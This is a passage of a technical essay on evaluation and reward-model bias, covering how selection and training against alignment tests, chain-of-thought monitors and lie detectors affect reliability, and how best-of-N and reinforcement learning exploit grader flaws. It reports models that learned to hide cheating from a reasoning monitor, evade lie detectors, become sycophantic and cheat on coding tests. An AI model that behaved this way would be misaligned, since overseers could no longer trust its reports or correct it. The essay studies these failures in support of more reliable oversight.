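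In this extreme case, the chance that a passing model is aligned depends on how many models failed before it. If the first model passes, the chance is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, it is 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. A milder correlation lowers the chance less. If 19% of ideas work in one possible world and 1% in another, and the two worlds are equally likely, redrawing until a model passes gives about a 38% chance that it is aligned.

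Selection helps whenever some ideas work and others do not, which is likely even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. But the developer should treat each failure as evidence about the remaining ideas, and a long run of failures as a reason to distrust the eventual pass.

### Choosing the next idea from earlier results

Developers usually choose the next idea by looking at what failed, which makes the process adaptive. This need not make sampling error worse. Suppose the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The developer then reaches the twentieth idea only after 19 failures, so the feedback leading to it is always the same. All 20 ideas are in effect on a list fixed in advance.

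With 1,000 independently drawn scenarios, the union bound gives 95% confidence that all 20 measured rates of misbehaviour are within 5.8 percentage points of their population values. If the developer saw exact scores, the margin would be 26 points. Reading the failed scenarios could reveal even more than the scores do.

A developer who sees only pass-or-fail answers can still drift into the test's blind spots. If 10% of the later ideas still work, but misaligned models from those ideas pass half the time instead of 10% of the time, a model that passes has only a 17% chance of being aligned. The developer may also have learned which ideas are bad, in which case more than 10% of the later ideas will work.

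Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied an adaptive search of this kind. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to reduce one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, in small language models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. The agents shared their results and used them to choose what to try next.

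Chen and colleagues note that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is. If all 150 were equally good and their errors unrelated, the top score would be too high by about 2.6 standard errors. The researchers therefore kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures they studied, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. They then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen one with automated audits they had not used in the selection.

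The search thus found real improvements, but beating an untrained model does not show that the agents' own scores were accurate. Optimising several benchmarks also worked better than optimising one, which produced gains that did not generalise.

### When training on the test is better

Training on a test makes it less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. Bayes' rule combines the two effects:

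odds of alignment after a pass = (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes) × odds of alignment before the test

In MacDermott's example, selection gives even odds of alignment (9 × 1/9). Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but also makes misaligned models three times as likely to pass. The odds are then 3 × 3/7, a 56% chance of alignment, and the developer needs only about two attempts to get a pass. But training that makes the test useless has to raise the share of aligned models above 50% to do better than selection.

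The case for training is stronger when each attempt is expensive. A developer who can afford to train only one model, and will deploy it whatever the result, gains nothing by holding a test in reserve.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reviews experiments that support both sides. OpenAI researchers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. FAR, a research organisation, trained models against a lie detector. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training strongly penalised moving away from an honest starting model, they lied less than 25% of the time.

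The essay tentatively favours training on some measures of good behaviour and reserving others for evaluation. The reserved measures are useful only if they catch models that have learned to satisfy the measures used in training. A detector kept out of training can still lose its value if it has nearly the same blind spots as one the developer trained against.

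## Evaluator bias, which more holdout data does not remove

The gap between what an evaluator reports and what a developer wants to know has two parts:

measured score − true value = (measured score − population score) + (population score − true value)

The first bracket is the sampling error, and the second is the evaluator bias, which includes a safety test's blind spots. For a policy trained on a reward model, the true value is the average of what the reward is meant to predict, such as how helpful the answers are.

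The guarantees of adaptive data analysis limit only the first bracket, the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, the description-length theorem and the transfer theorems all bound the gap between the sample average and the population average of a function with values between 0 and 1, and none of them involves the true value. If a broken reward model gave every output full marks, the theorems would still apply and the sampling error would be zero.

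### A flaw in one answer out of a thousand

Suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 1. The reference policy (the policy before optimisation) gives genuine answers 99.9% of the time. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, and the grader scores them correctly. The other 0.1% of answers are worthless, but the grader scores them 1.

If experts check 10,000 answers from the reference policy, they will find about ten worthless ones, give or take three. This gives a good estimate of the flaw's rate, and the flaw looks harmless because it raises the reference policy's average score by only 0.001, from a true value of about 0.40.

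Suppose training produces a policy that gives only the worthless answers. Its score is 1 and its true value is 0. Every prompt gets the same score, so there is no sampling error, and testing ten million more prompts would still give a score of 1.

Much weaker optimisation can also find the flaw. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy produces N candidate answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1,000, the chance that at least one candidate is worthless is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The system then always returns a worthless candidate, because no genuine answer scores above 0.8. The returned answers have an average score of 0.93 but an average true value of 0.29, which is worse than generating a single answer and returning it. The average true value is highest, at about 0.75, with 31 candidates, when the chance that any of them is worthless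 is only 3%.

### How far the bias can grow

A short calculation limits the evaluator bias under any new policy. Let b(y) be the score of output y minus its true value, and let e be the root-mean-square of b(y) over the reference policy's outputs. Let w(y) be the probability that the new policy gives to y, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives to it. Averaging b under the new policy is the same as averaging w·b under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

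average of b under the new policy ≤ √(average of w² under the reference policy) · e = √C · e

C is the coverage, the average of w under the new policy, which equals the average of w² under the reference policy. It is 1 if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy shifts toward outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, so a large C means poor coverage.

In the example, b is 1 on 0.1% of the outputs and 0 on the rest, so e = √0.001, or about 0.032. A policy that gives only the worthless answers, in the same proportions as before, makes each of them 1,000 times as likely, so C = 1,000. The bound is √1,000 × √0.001 = 1, which equals the true bias. They are equal because Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when w is proportional to b, and here both are constant on the worthless answers and zero elsewhere.

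The bound is also close to the true bias for a policy that gives a worthless answer 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This policy's coverage is 10.8, so the bound is 0.104, and the true bias is 0.1.

Best-of-N can return an output only if it is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times the output's original probability. C is therefore at most N, and the bias is at most √N·e. This bound can be loose. In the example with ten candidates, the bound is 0.1, but the true bias is 0.01.

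Checking more of the reference policy's outputs improves the estimate of e but does not reduce e, and it can easily miss a rare flaw. If experts find no worthless answers among 10,000, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%. A flaw at that rate could still inflate the score of a policy with C = 100 by 17 percentage points. Checking the new policy's own outputs is far more efficient. Ten of them would expose the policy that gives only worthless answers.

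### A limit for every selection rule

Could a cleverer way of using the scores avoid the problem? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it could not do so in general. They consider any rule that samples outputs from the reference policy, sees their rewards and probabilities, and returns one output. They measure its regret, which is the true value of some comparison policy minus the true value of what the rule returns. For any such rule and any C from 16 up to the largest coverage possible, there is a true reward, a reward model with error e and a comparison policy with coverage of at most C for which the regret is at least

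¼ · √C · e

The proof uses a reward model that scores every output zero, so the scores carry no information. It then defines a true reward that favours outputs the comparison policy produces more often than the rule does, using the equality case of Cauchy–Schwarz. This true reward can fall outside the range assumed elsewhere in the paper, so the result is more reliable as a statement of how the loss grows than as an exact figure.

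Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. It may not find a good answer if it samples few candidates, and it becomes more likely to exploit a flaw in the evaluator as it samples more. Huang and colleagues show that the regret of Best-of-N can grow as √N·e, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case regret shrinks only as e^(2/3), which is about 0.1 for e = 0.032, ignoring constants.

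Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much more likely any output can become. It accepts a candidate with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold set by a parameter β. In the example with β = 0.1, only 0.6% of the returned answers are worthless and the average true value is 0.66, however many candidates the system draws. Best-of-N does better in this example if N is well chosen, since best-of-31 reaches an average true value of 0.75. With β close to e/√C, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism matches the lower bound up to a constant, but a developer seldom knows e or C.

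### Choosing with noisy scores

Although the noise used for differential privacy does not correct a biased score, it can weaken the selection that exploits the bias. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, study a private form of best-of-N that works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates from the reference policy and compute their rewards.
2. Add independent noise to each reward, drawn from a Gumbel distribution of scale σ.
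3. Return the candidate with the highest noisy reward.

The Gumbel distribution is convenient because it gives candidate i a simple probability of winning:

exp(rᵢ/σ) / ( exp(r₁/σ) + … + exp(r_N/σ) )

where rᵢ is the candidate's reward. A small σ gives ordinary best-of-N, and a large one makes the choice nearly random.

The noise protects the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model. If replacing one person's data changes any reward by at most Δ, the numerator and denominator of each answer's probability each change by a factor of at most exp(Δ/σ). Each returned answer is therefore (ε, 0)-differentially private with ε = 2Δ/σ.

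Jain and colleagues then assume that the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation e. With enough candidates, the regret against a comparison policy with coverage C is at most of order

σC + e²/σ + √C·e

The first term is the loss from passing over good answers because of the noise. The second is the average amount by which the reward model overrates the chosen answer. The two terms are equal at σ = e/√C, where the bound is 3√C·e, within a constant of the lower limit.

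In the paper's example, e = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2. The best σ is then about 0.25, which gives ε of about 0.8. Jain and colleagues call privacy "free" for any larger ε, because good selection already needs more noise than that ε requires. This is right only if the developer keeps σ at 0.25. A developer who used the minimum noise for ε = 8 would set σ to 0.025, and the second term would rise from 0.5 to 4.9.

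The number of candidates needed grows at least as fast as exp(R/σ), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 and σ = 0.25, exp(R/σ) is about 500 million.

### Why the shape of the errors matters

The second term in the bound, e²/σ, depends on the assumption of normal errors. With unlimited candidates, the method chooses each output with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/σ). If the errors are normal and unrelated to true quality, an error of size x has a density proportional to

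exp( −x²/(2e²) + x/σ )

This is again a normal density with standard deviation e, but its mean is e²/σ instead of zero.

The example with the worthless answers violates the assumption, because its errors are rare and large. For σ = 0.05, the formula gives an average overestimate of 0.02. The actual overestimate is 0.47, because a worthless answer with full marks gets so much weight that 47% of the returned answers are worthless. Raising σ to 0.2 reduces the overestimate to about 0.01, but the choice among the genuine answers becomes less careful. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that without normal errors the term can grow exponentially in R/σ, and that their formula for the "free" level of privacy no longer holds.

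They also compare this overestimate, which they call the hacking gap, with that of ordinary best-of-N. The paper states that the gap for ordinary best-of-N grows without bound at the rate e/log N. That expression shrinks as N grows, so it can't be right. The appendix gives e·√(log N), which follows from a short argument. The error of the chosen candidate is at most the largest of the N errors. Let M be the expected value of that largest error. For any positive λ,

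exp(λM) ≤ N · exp(λ²e²/2)

because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of all N, each of which has expected value exp(λ²e²/2). Taking logarithms gives M ≤ ln N/λ + λe²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/e, where it equals

e · √(2 ln N)

If all the candidates are equally good, best-of-N picks the one with the largest error. For normal errors and large N, the expected gap is then close to the bound. With e = 0.35, it is about 1.1 for 1,000 candidates and 1.7 for a million. With private selection at σ = 0.25, the gap levels off at 0.49.

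### What the noise achieved in experiments

Jain and colleagues tested the method with four reward models on three sets of questions: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a multiple-choice exam (MMLU), and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary best-of-N first and the private version second, both with 4,096 candidates.

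| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst | −5.2 → 0.3 | 2.5 → 2.3 | −5.2 → 1.3 |
| Gemma | −1.9 → 1.2 | 5.5 → 4.2 | 2.1 → 2.9 |
| Llama | 7.6 → 6.9 | −12.7 → 1.9 | 10.8 → 9.1 |
| Armo | 6.5 → 5.8 | 8.4 → 3.4 | 6.1 → 4.5 |

In four of the twelve cases, ordinary best-of-N was less accurate than the reference policy. Noise raised accuracy above the reference policy's in all four, though sometimes by less than the standard error. In seven of the other eight cases, noise lowered accuracy. Noise therefore protects against a bad reward model but usually reduces accuracy when the reward model is good.

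The improvement seems to come from the softer choice, not from privacy itself. Jain and colleagues also added noise to InferenceTimePessimism, which already softens the choice. The version without noise was more accurate in 11 of the 12 cases, although most of the differences were small.

### Flaws that all the training data share

Could private training at least prevent the reward model from learning a bias in the first place? It can limit a quirk that comes from one person's data, but not a flaw that runs through all the data. Liu and colleagues describe the standard way to fit a reward model to human comparisons. It assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

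1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)) )

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The fitted reward of the longer answer is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.45. A million comparisons would narrow the interval around 0.41 without moving it towards the correct value of zero.

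Differential privacy hardly changes this. To publish the 60% figure with ε = 0.1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise of about a tenth of a percentage point, which typically shifts the reward difference by about 0.004. Replacing one comparison has almost no effect on the majority's preference, so a private procedure can still learn it. If all 10,000 comparisons changed, the privacy guarantee would allow the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to exp(1,000), which is effectively no restriction. Low sampling error here means that the reward model has accurately learned a preference that people really have but that is a poor guide to quality.

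Using several reward models has a similar weakness if they learn from the same data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how often the language model Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. The rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning and 67.6% after. Averaging several reward models reduced the rate to 49.8%, and retraining on examples where reward models disagreed reduced it to 47.6%. Beigi and colleagues attribute the second method's remaining gap to biases that the reward models share, which cause no disagreement between them.

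### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who knows about a bias can try to remove it from the reward, but selection may then amplify the remaining biases. Suppose a score is the sum of quality, length and confident tone, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and only quality matters. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on each of the three. If the developer removes length from the score, the winner is of average length but 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on both quality and confidence, on average. The correction has improved quality but also made the answers more overconfident, even though confidence has the same weight in the score as before.

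Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, report such a shift in a trained language model. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a published reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. From no penalty to the strong one, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
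|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

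Lamparth and colleagues propose that a length penalty leads models to express less doubt, and that reward models wrongly score the result as confidence. This fits the rise in stated confidence, but confidence rose only four points while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy directly. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it does not show how common the effect is.

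A correction can also seem to work because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before.

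The paper proves that scores on a fixed set of outputs cannot in general distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in their reference policy. They share the same fixed outputs, original reward, corrected reward and true reward, so every score on those outputs is the same in all four, even if it uses the true reward. After optimisation, the first case is a clean success, the second improves true reward but strengthens another bias, the third strengthens another bias without improving true reward, and the fourth lowers true reward without affecting the other biases. The outcomes differ because the policies move towards different outputs, and the fixed set does not show which ones.

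A second theorem describes a test that would be enough to show that a correction reduced one bias without shifting the policy to another. The developer has to optimise one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then compare the two policies' own outputs on true value and on every other known bias. This requires a trustworthy measure of true value and a complete list of biases, which developers rarely have. Checking only length, confidence and sycophancy cannot rule out a shift to another bias. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. Twelve showed an improvement in optimised policies but did not track the other biases.

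Beigi and colleagues try to find exploits without listing them in advance. They train one language model, the Hacker, to get high rewards from a fixed reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker also gets a higher reward if it evades the Auditor. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy, reducing the reward for any answer that the Auditor classifies as exploitative.

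With this method, Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers 36.4% of the time, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning, while remaining almost as helpful as under ordinary training. In a coding task, the method reduced the rate of cheating on tests from 56.9% to 18.4%, still above the 3.8% before reinforcement learning. Exploitation can also spread, as a Hacker rewarded only for cheating on code became 22.5% more sycophantic.

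The Auditor is also an evaluator and may be biased. Its examples of genuine answers come from the same human preference data as the reward model, although the researchers check them against separate measures of correctness. To find examples of exploitation, they look for answers that earn unusually high rewards. In the reward model's representation, these answers must also differ from rejected answers in a different direction than preferred answers do. If people consistently prefer answers with a particular flaw, an answer with that flaw may differ in the same direction as the preferred answers, and the Auditor may learn to treat it as genuine.

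## Query counts, optimisation distance and access to gradients

The harder training pushes a policy towards high scores, the more of a reward model's bias the policy can exploit. Adaptive data analysis would measure this pressure by counting queries. Suppose a training run scores 500 outputs in each of 2,000 updates, or a million in all. If noise is added to the answers, the sample size needed grows with the square root of the number of queries, so answering a million queries to within ten percentage points would take a sample of order 100,000, ignoring constants. Reward models usually return exact scores, and the worst-case error is then large once the number of queries is comparable to the sample size.

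These figures are only orders of magnitude, because it isn't clear what to count. If the training prompts are the sample, each update makes one query, for the current version's average reward, and the run makes 2,000 queries instead of a million. The count also ignores how the optimiser uses the scores. Best-of-1,000 on 1,000 prompts also takes a million scores, but it starts afresh on every prompt, while a policy in training carries what it learned from one prompt to the next. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, just over a million in total, without training a policy.

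### Distance from the reference policy

Researchers who study reward models usually measure how far the policy has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is

KL = average of ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over outputs y drawn from π

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are the same, and it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. When there are many prompts, researchers average it over them. Coverage, C, averages the same ratio without the logarithm, so the KL divergence is never more than ln C. The policy that gives only the grader's worthless answers, each 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the reference policy.

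For best-of-N, a short calculation gives the distance. Let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1). The KL is the average of the logarithm of this density. Since ln u averages −1/N for the best of N, the result is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

or about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

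The formula assumes that no two candidates tie, and otherwise it is only an upper limit. If the reference policy has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-1,000 almost always returns the better one, so its distance from the reference policy is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) handles such cases with a bound equal to the average of ln((1 − (1 − p)^N)/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of the returned output. In this example, the bound is also 0.69 nats.

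The optimisation distance is closely related to the information needed to identify the best candidate. Identifying one of N = 1,000 candidates takes ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, or about ten bits. This is also the KL divergence between choosing the best candidate and choosing one at random, for someone who sees the whole list. Someone who sees only the returned answer has less information, so the distance is smaller by (N − 1)/N, or nearly one nat.

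KL limits how much a policy can gain. For any function f of the output, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Suppose rewards under the reference policy are normal with standard deviation σ, and let f be t times the reward minus its mean. Then

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t, and the best choice of t gives a gain of at most σ·√(2·KL). Aouad and colleagues trace this square root to the work of Russo and Zou, whose bound has the same form with mutual information in place of KL. The table compares the limit with the average score of the best of N candidates.

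| Candidates (N) | Cost of naming the winner | KL | Limit on the gain | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 nats | 1.4 nats | 1.7σ | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 4.6 nats | 3.6 nats | 2.7σ | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 5.9 nats | 3.4σ | 3.2σ |
| 60,000 | 11.0 nats | 10.0 nats | 4.5σ | 4.3σ |

The same argument limits how much the reward model overrates the new policy's outputs, but only if the reward model's errors are also normally distributed. The policy that gives a worthless answer 10% of the time is 0.37 nats from the reference policy. With e = 0.032, the formula for normal errors puts the overestimate at no more than 0.027, but the actual overestimate is 0.1. A policy can therefore exploit a rare, large error while staying close to the reference policy.

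KL also limits how much a single output reveals about the evaluator's data. If the reference policy does not depend on those data, the mutual information between the data and one output is at most the KL averaged over possible datasets. This bound does not limit what thousands of outputs reveal together, or what someone could learn from the policy's parameters.

### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes with this distance. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement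 learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the proxy (α is not the accuracy of earlier sections). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right there.

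Policies overoptimised larger proxies less. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Results from only two policy sizes are weak evidence about much more capable policies, and the researchers warn that their curves may no longer hold once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

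Noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Some of the increase in proxy score from selection is noise, but the expected gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data.

They also found that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimise. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of scores read. Under best-of-N, d grows only as √(ln N), so the same number of scores can correspond to very different distances. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against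 the proxy score instead of KL. Penalising KL during training worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

The formula suggests that replacing the reward model during training would help. Suppose training covers the same total distance in k stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons. If distances add up and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is β·d·ln k higher than with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this increase but did not test it. Replacing the reward model at each stage resembles giving each round of queries its own data.

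### What later work confirms and revises

The rise and fall also occur in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to those in the data set. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the general shape more than the formula's logarithm.

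True reward need not rise and fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four patterns as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem says that for best-of-N and similar methods, no others are possible for any bounded true reward. That is too broad. Suppose the true value is 1 for outputs whose proxy scores lie between the median and the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th percentile, and 1 above that, with 0 for everything below the median. The average true value is then

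0.99^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.9999^N

which is 0.49 for one candidate, 0.92 for seven, 0.06 for 500 and 0.99 for 50,000. It rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true value, as a function of the proxy's ranking, has at most one turning point. This matters because Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to find the best number of candidates.

Aouad and colleagues supply the law for data that was missing in 2022. In their model, people make M comparisons between answers whose true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

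σ·√( 2·min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The KL part is the limit derived above. The other part holds because the comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and give no information about the rest. At best, the policy finds the answer with the highest reward among those 2pM.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic laws, although √(ln M) fitted the larger proxies better. Under either law, extra data bring small gains. If the peak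 were simply proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

The experiment always asked for 300 comparisons per prompt, so more comparisons also meant more prompts, and either could have produced the improvement. The theory also doesn't explain the fall after the peak, since it describes a policy that makes the best possible use of the data. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL grow in line with ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p, which a developer does not know, is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. For 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 12.6 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt and 5.7 nats if one in a thousand is.

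Other work shows that a large distance can be harmless. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares policies trained without a KL penalty. One was trained on an ordinary reward model and another on a reward model adjusted to give cautious scores. Both moved far from the reference policy, but the first performed badly and the second performed well. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple reason why distance alone cannot show how dangerous optimisation is. If the evaluator adds the same constant to every true reward, its scores are wrong but still rank the outputs correctly, so no amount of selection does harm.

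A short edit to a prompt can also move a policy a long way, so limiting a prompt's length doesn't limit the KL. Wahi reports that a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. That shift requires a KL of at least 0.7 nats, about the distance of best-of-five, and the true distance could be much larger.

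### From scores to gradients

In the reinforcement learning and best-of-N experiments above, the optimiser had black-box access, so it received only scores. With white-box access it also has the reward model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in an answer's internal representation. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and each enters the reward model as 1,000 numbers, a single gradient contains a million slopes, one for each number. Estimating them by changing one number at a time would take about a million scores, as many as the whole training run used. Text can only change by whole tokens, so the slopes are only a rough guide to which changes would raise the score.

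Query counts stop being meaningful once a model's parameters are public, because anyone who has them can compute unlimited scores and gradients without querying the mechanism. The transcript then consists of one very long answer, the parameters themselves. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters of 16 bits each, that answer has 9.6 billion bits, compared with 16 million for a million scores of the same precision. For an answer that long, the description-length theorem would require a sample size of more than 300 billion to keep a later query within ten points. The parameters may contain far less information about the sample than their length suggests, but the length alone gives no useful guarantee.

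Scores can sometimes reveal as much as the reward model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, the scores of 1,000 suitably different answers determine every weight, so publishing the parameters adds no information. For a large neural network, the number of scores needed could be enormous.

The distance-based limits, √C·e and, for normal errors, e·√(2·KL), hold for every policy, however the optimiser found it. Access to gradients can still make it easier to find a policy that comes close to the limit. As Gao and colleagues point out, a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour while KL stays small.

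An experiment on audit sets gives some idea of what happens with each kind of access. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, reward a learning agent by the fall in its loss on a fixed audit set. If L(t) is the loss after step t, the total reward is

(L(0) − L(1)) + (L(1) − L(2)) + … + (L(T−1) − L(T)) = L(0) − L(T)

The agent cannot earn more by getting worse and then recovering, as it could if the system rewarded improvements and ignored declines. If the audit loss is within Δ of the population loss for every model the agent could reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many steps the agent takes. Adaptivity can still loosen this bound, because Δ must cover the models on every branch of the tree of possible analyses and may therefore be large.

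In Mittal and Gupta's tests, an attacker that saw only exact scores achieved an apparent improvement 3.24 greater than its true improvement, about twice the 2Δ threshold of 1.64. The gap exceeded the threshold in all 20 runs, so the attack must have reached models outside the set for which they had calculated Δ. Rounding the scores, releasing them through a Ladder, drawing fresh subsamples or releasing only one score kept the gap below the threshold. When they instead trained a model directly on a small audit set of 24 examples, its apparent improvement was 2.39 while its true performance worsened by 1.50, a gap of about 3.9. These results show that scores alone can be enough for severe overfitting, but they do not measure how much gradients add, because the two tests differed in more than access.

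### Publishing a privately trained reward model

White-box access does not always expose the training sample. For example, a developer could train the reward model on a set of human comparisons with an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure and then publish the parameters.

1. The parameters are a private output of the comparisons.
2. The policy's training uses the parameters, some prompts and random numbers, but not the comparisons. By post-processing, the final policy is as private as the parameters, after any number of gradient steps.
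3. By the swapping argument, if someone uses the policy to choose a query about the comparisons, its expected average on the sample exceeds its expected population average by at most exp(ε) − 1 + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, the limit is 10.5 points, however many steps the optimiser takes. The privacy loss occurs once, during training. The private selection method of Jain and colleagues instead adds noise to the scores of an ordinary reward model, and each answer adds to the privacy loss. At ε = 0.8 per answer, simple addition gives a total ε of 800 after 1,000 answers, which provides no meaningful protection.

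The guarantee holds only if the comparisons affect the policy through the reward model alone. The second step fails if a developer also fine-tunes the policy on them or uses them to choose between finished policies. Each time the reward model is retrained on the same comparisons, the total privacy loss grows, so ten versions with ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1. Someone who contributed 50 comparisons is less well protected than someone who contributed one, unless the procedure treats each person's data as a unit. The guarantee covers only the comparisons, so the policy can still overfit to its training prompts.

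Even when all these conditions are met, the policy can overoptimise. The guarantee covers new comparisons of the same kind as the old ones, but training moves the policy towards answers that those comparisons may not include. Private training also does not remove a bias that most of the data share, such as a preference for longer answers, and any optimiser can use the published parameters to compute the exact gradient of that bias.

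## Performative prediction, where deployment changes the population

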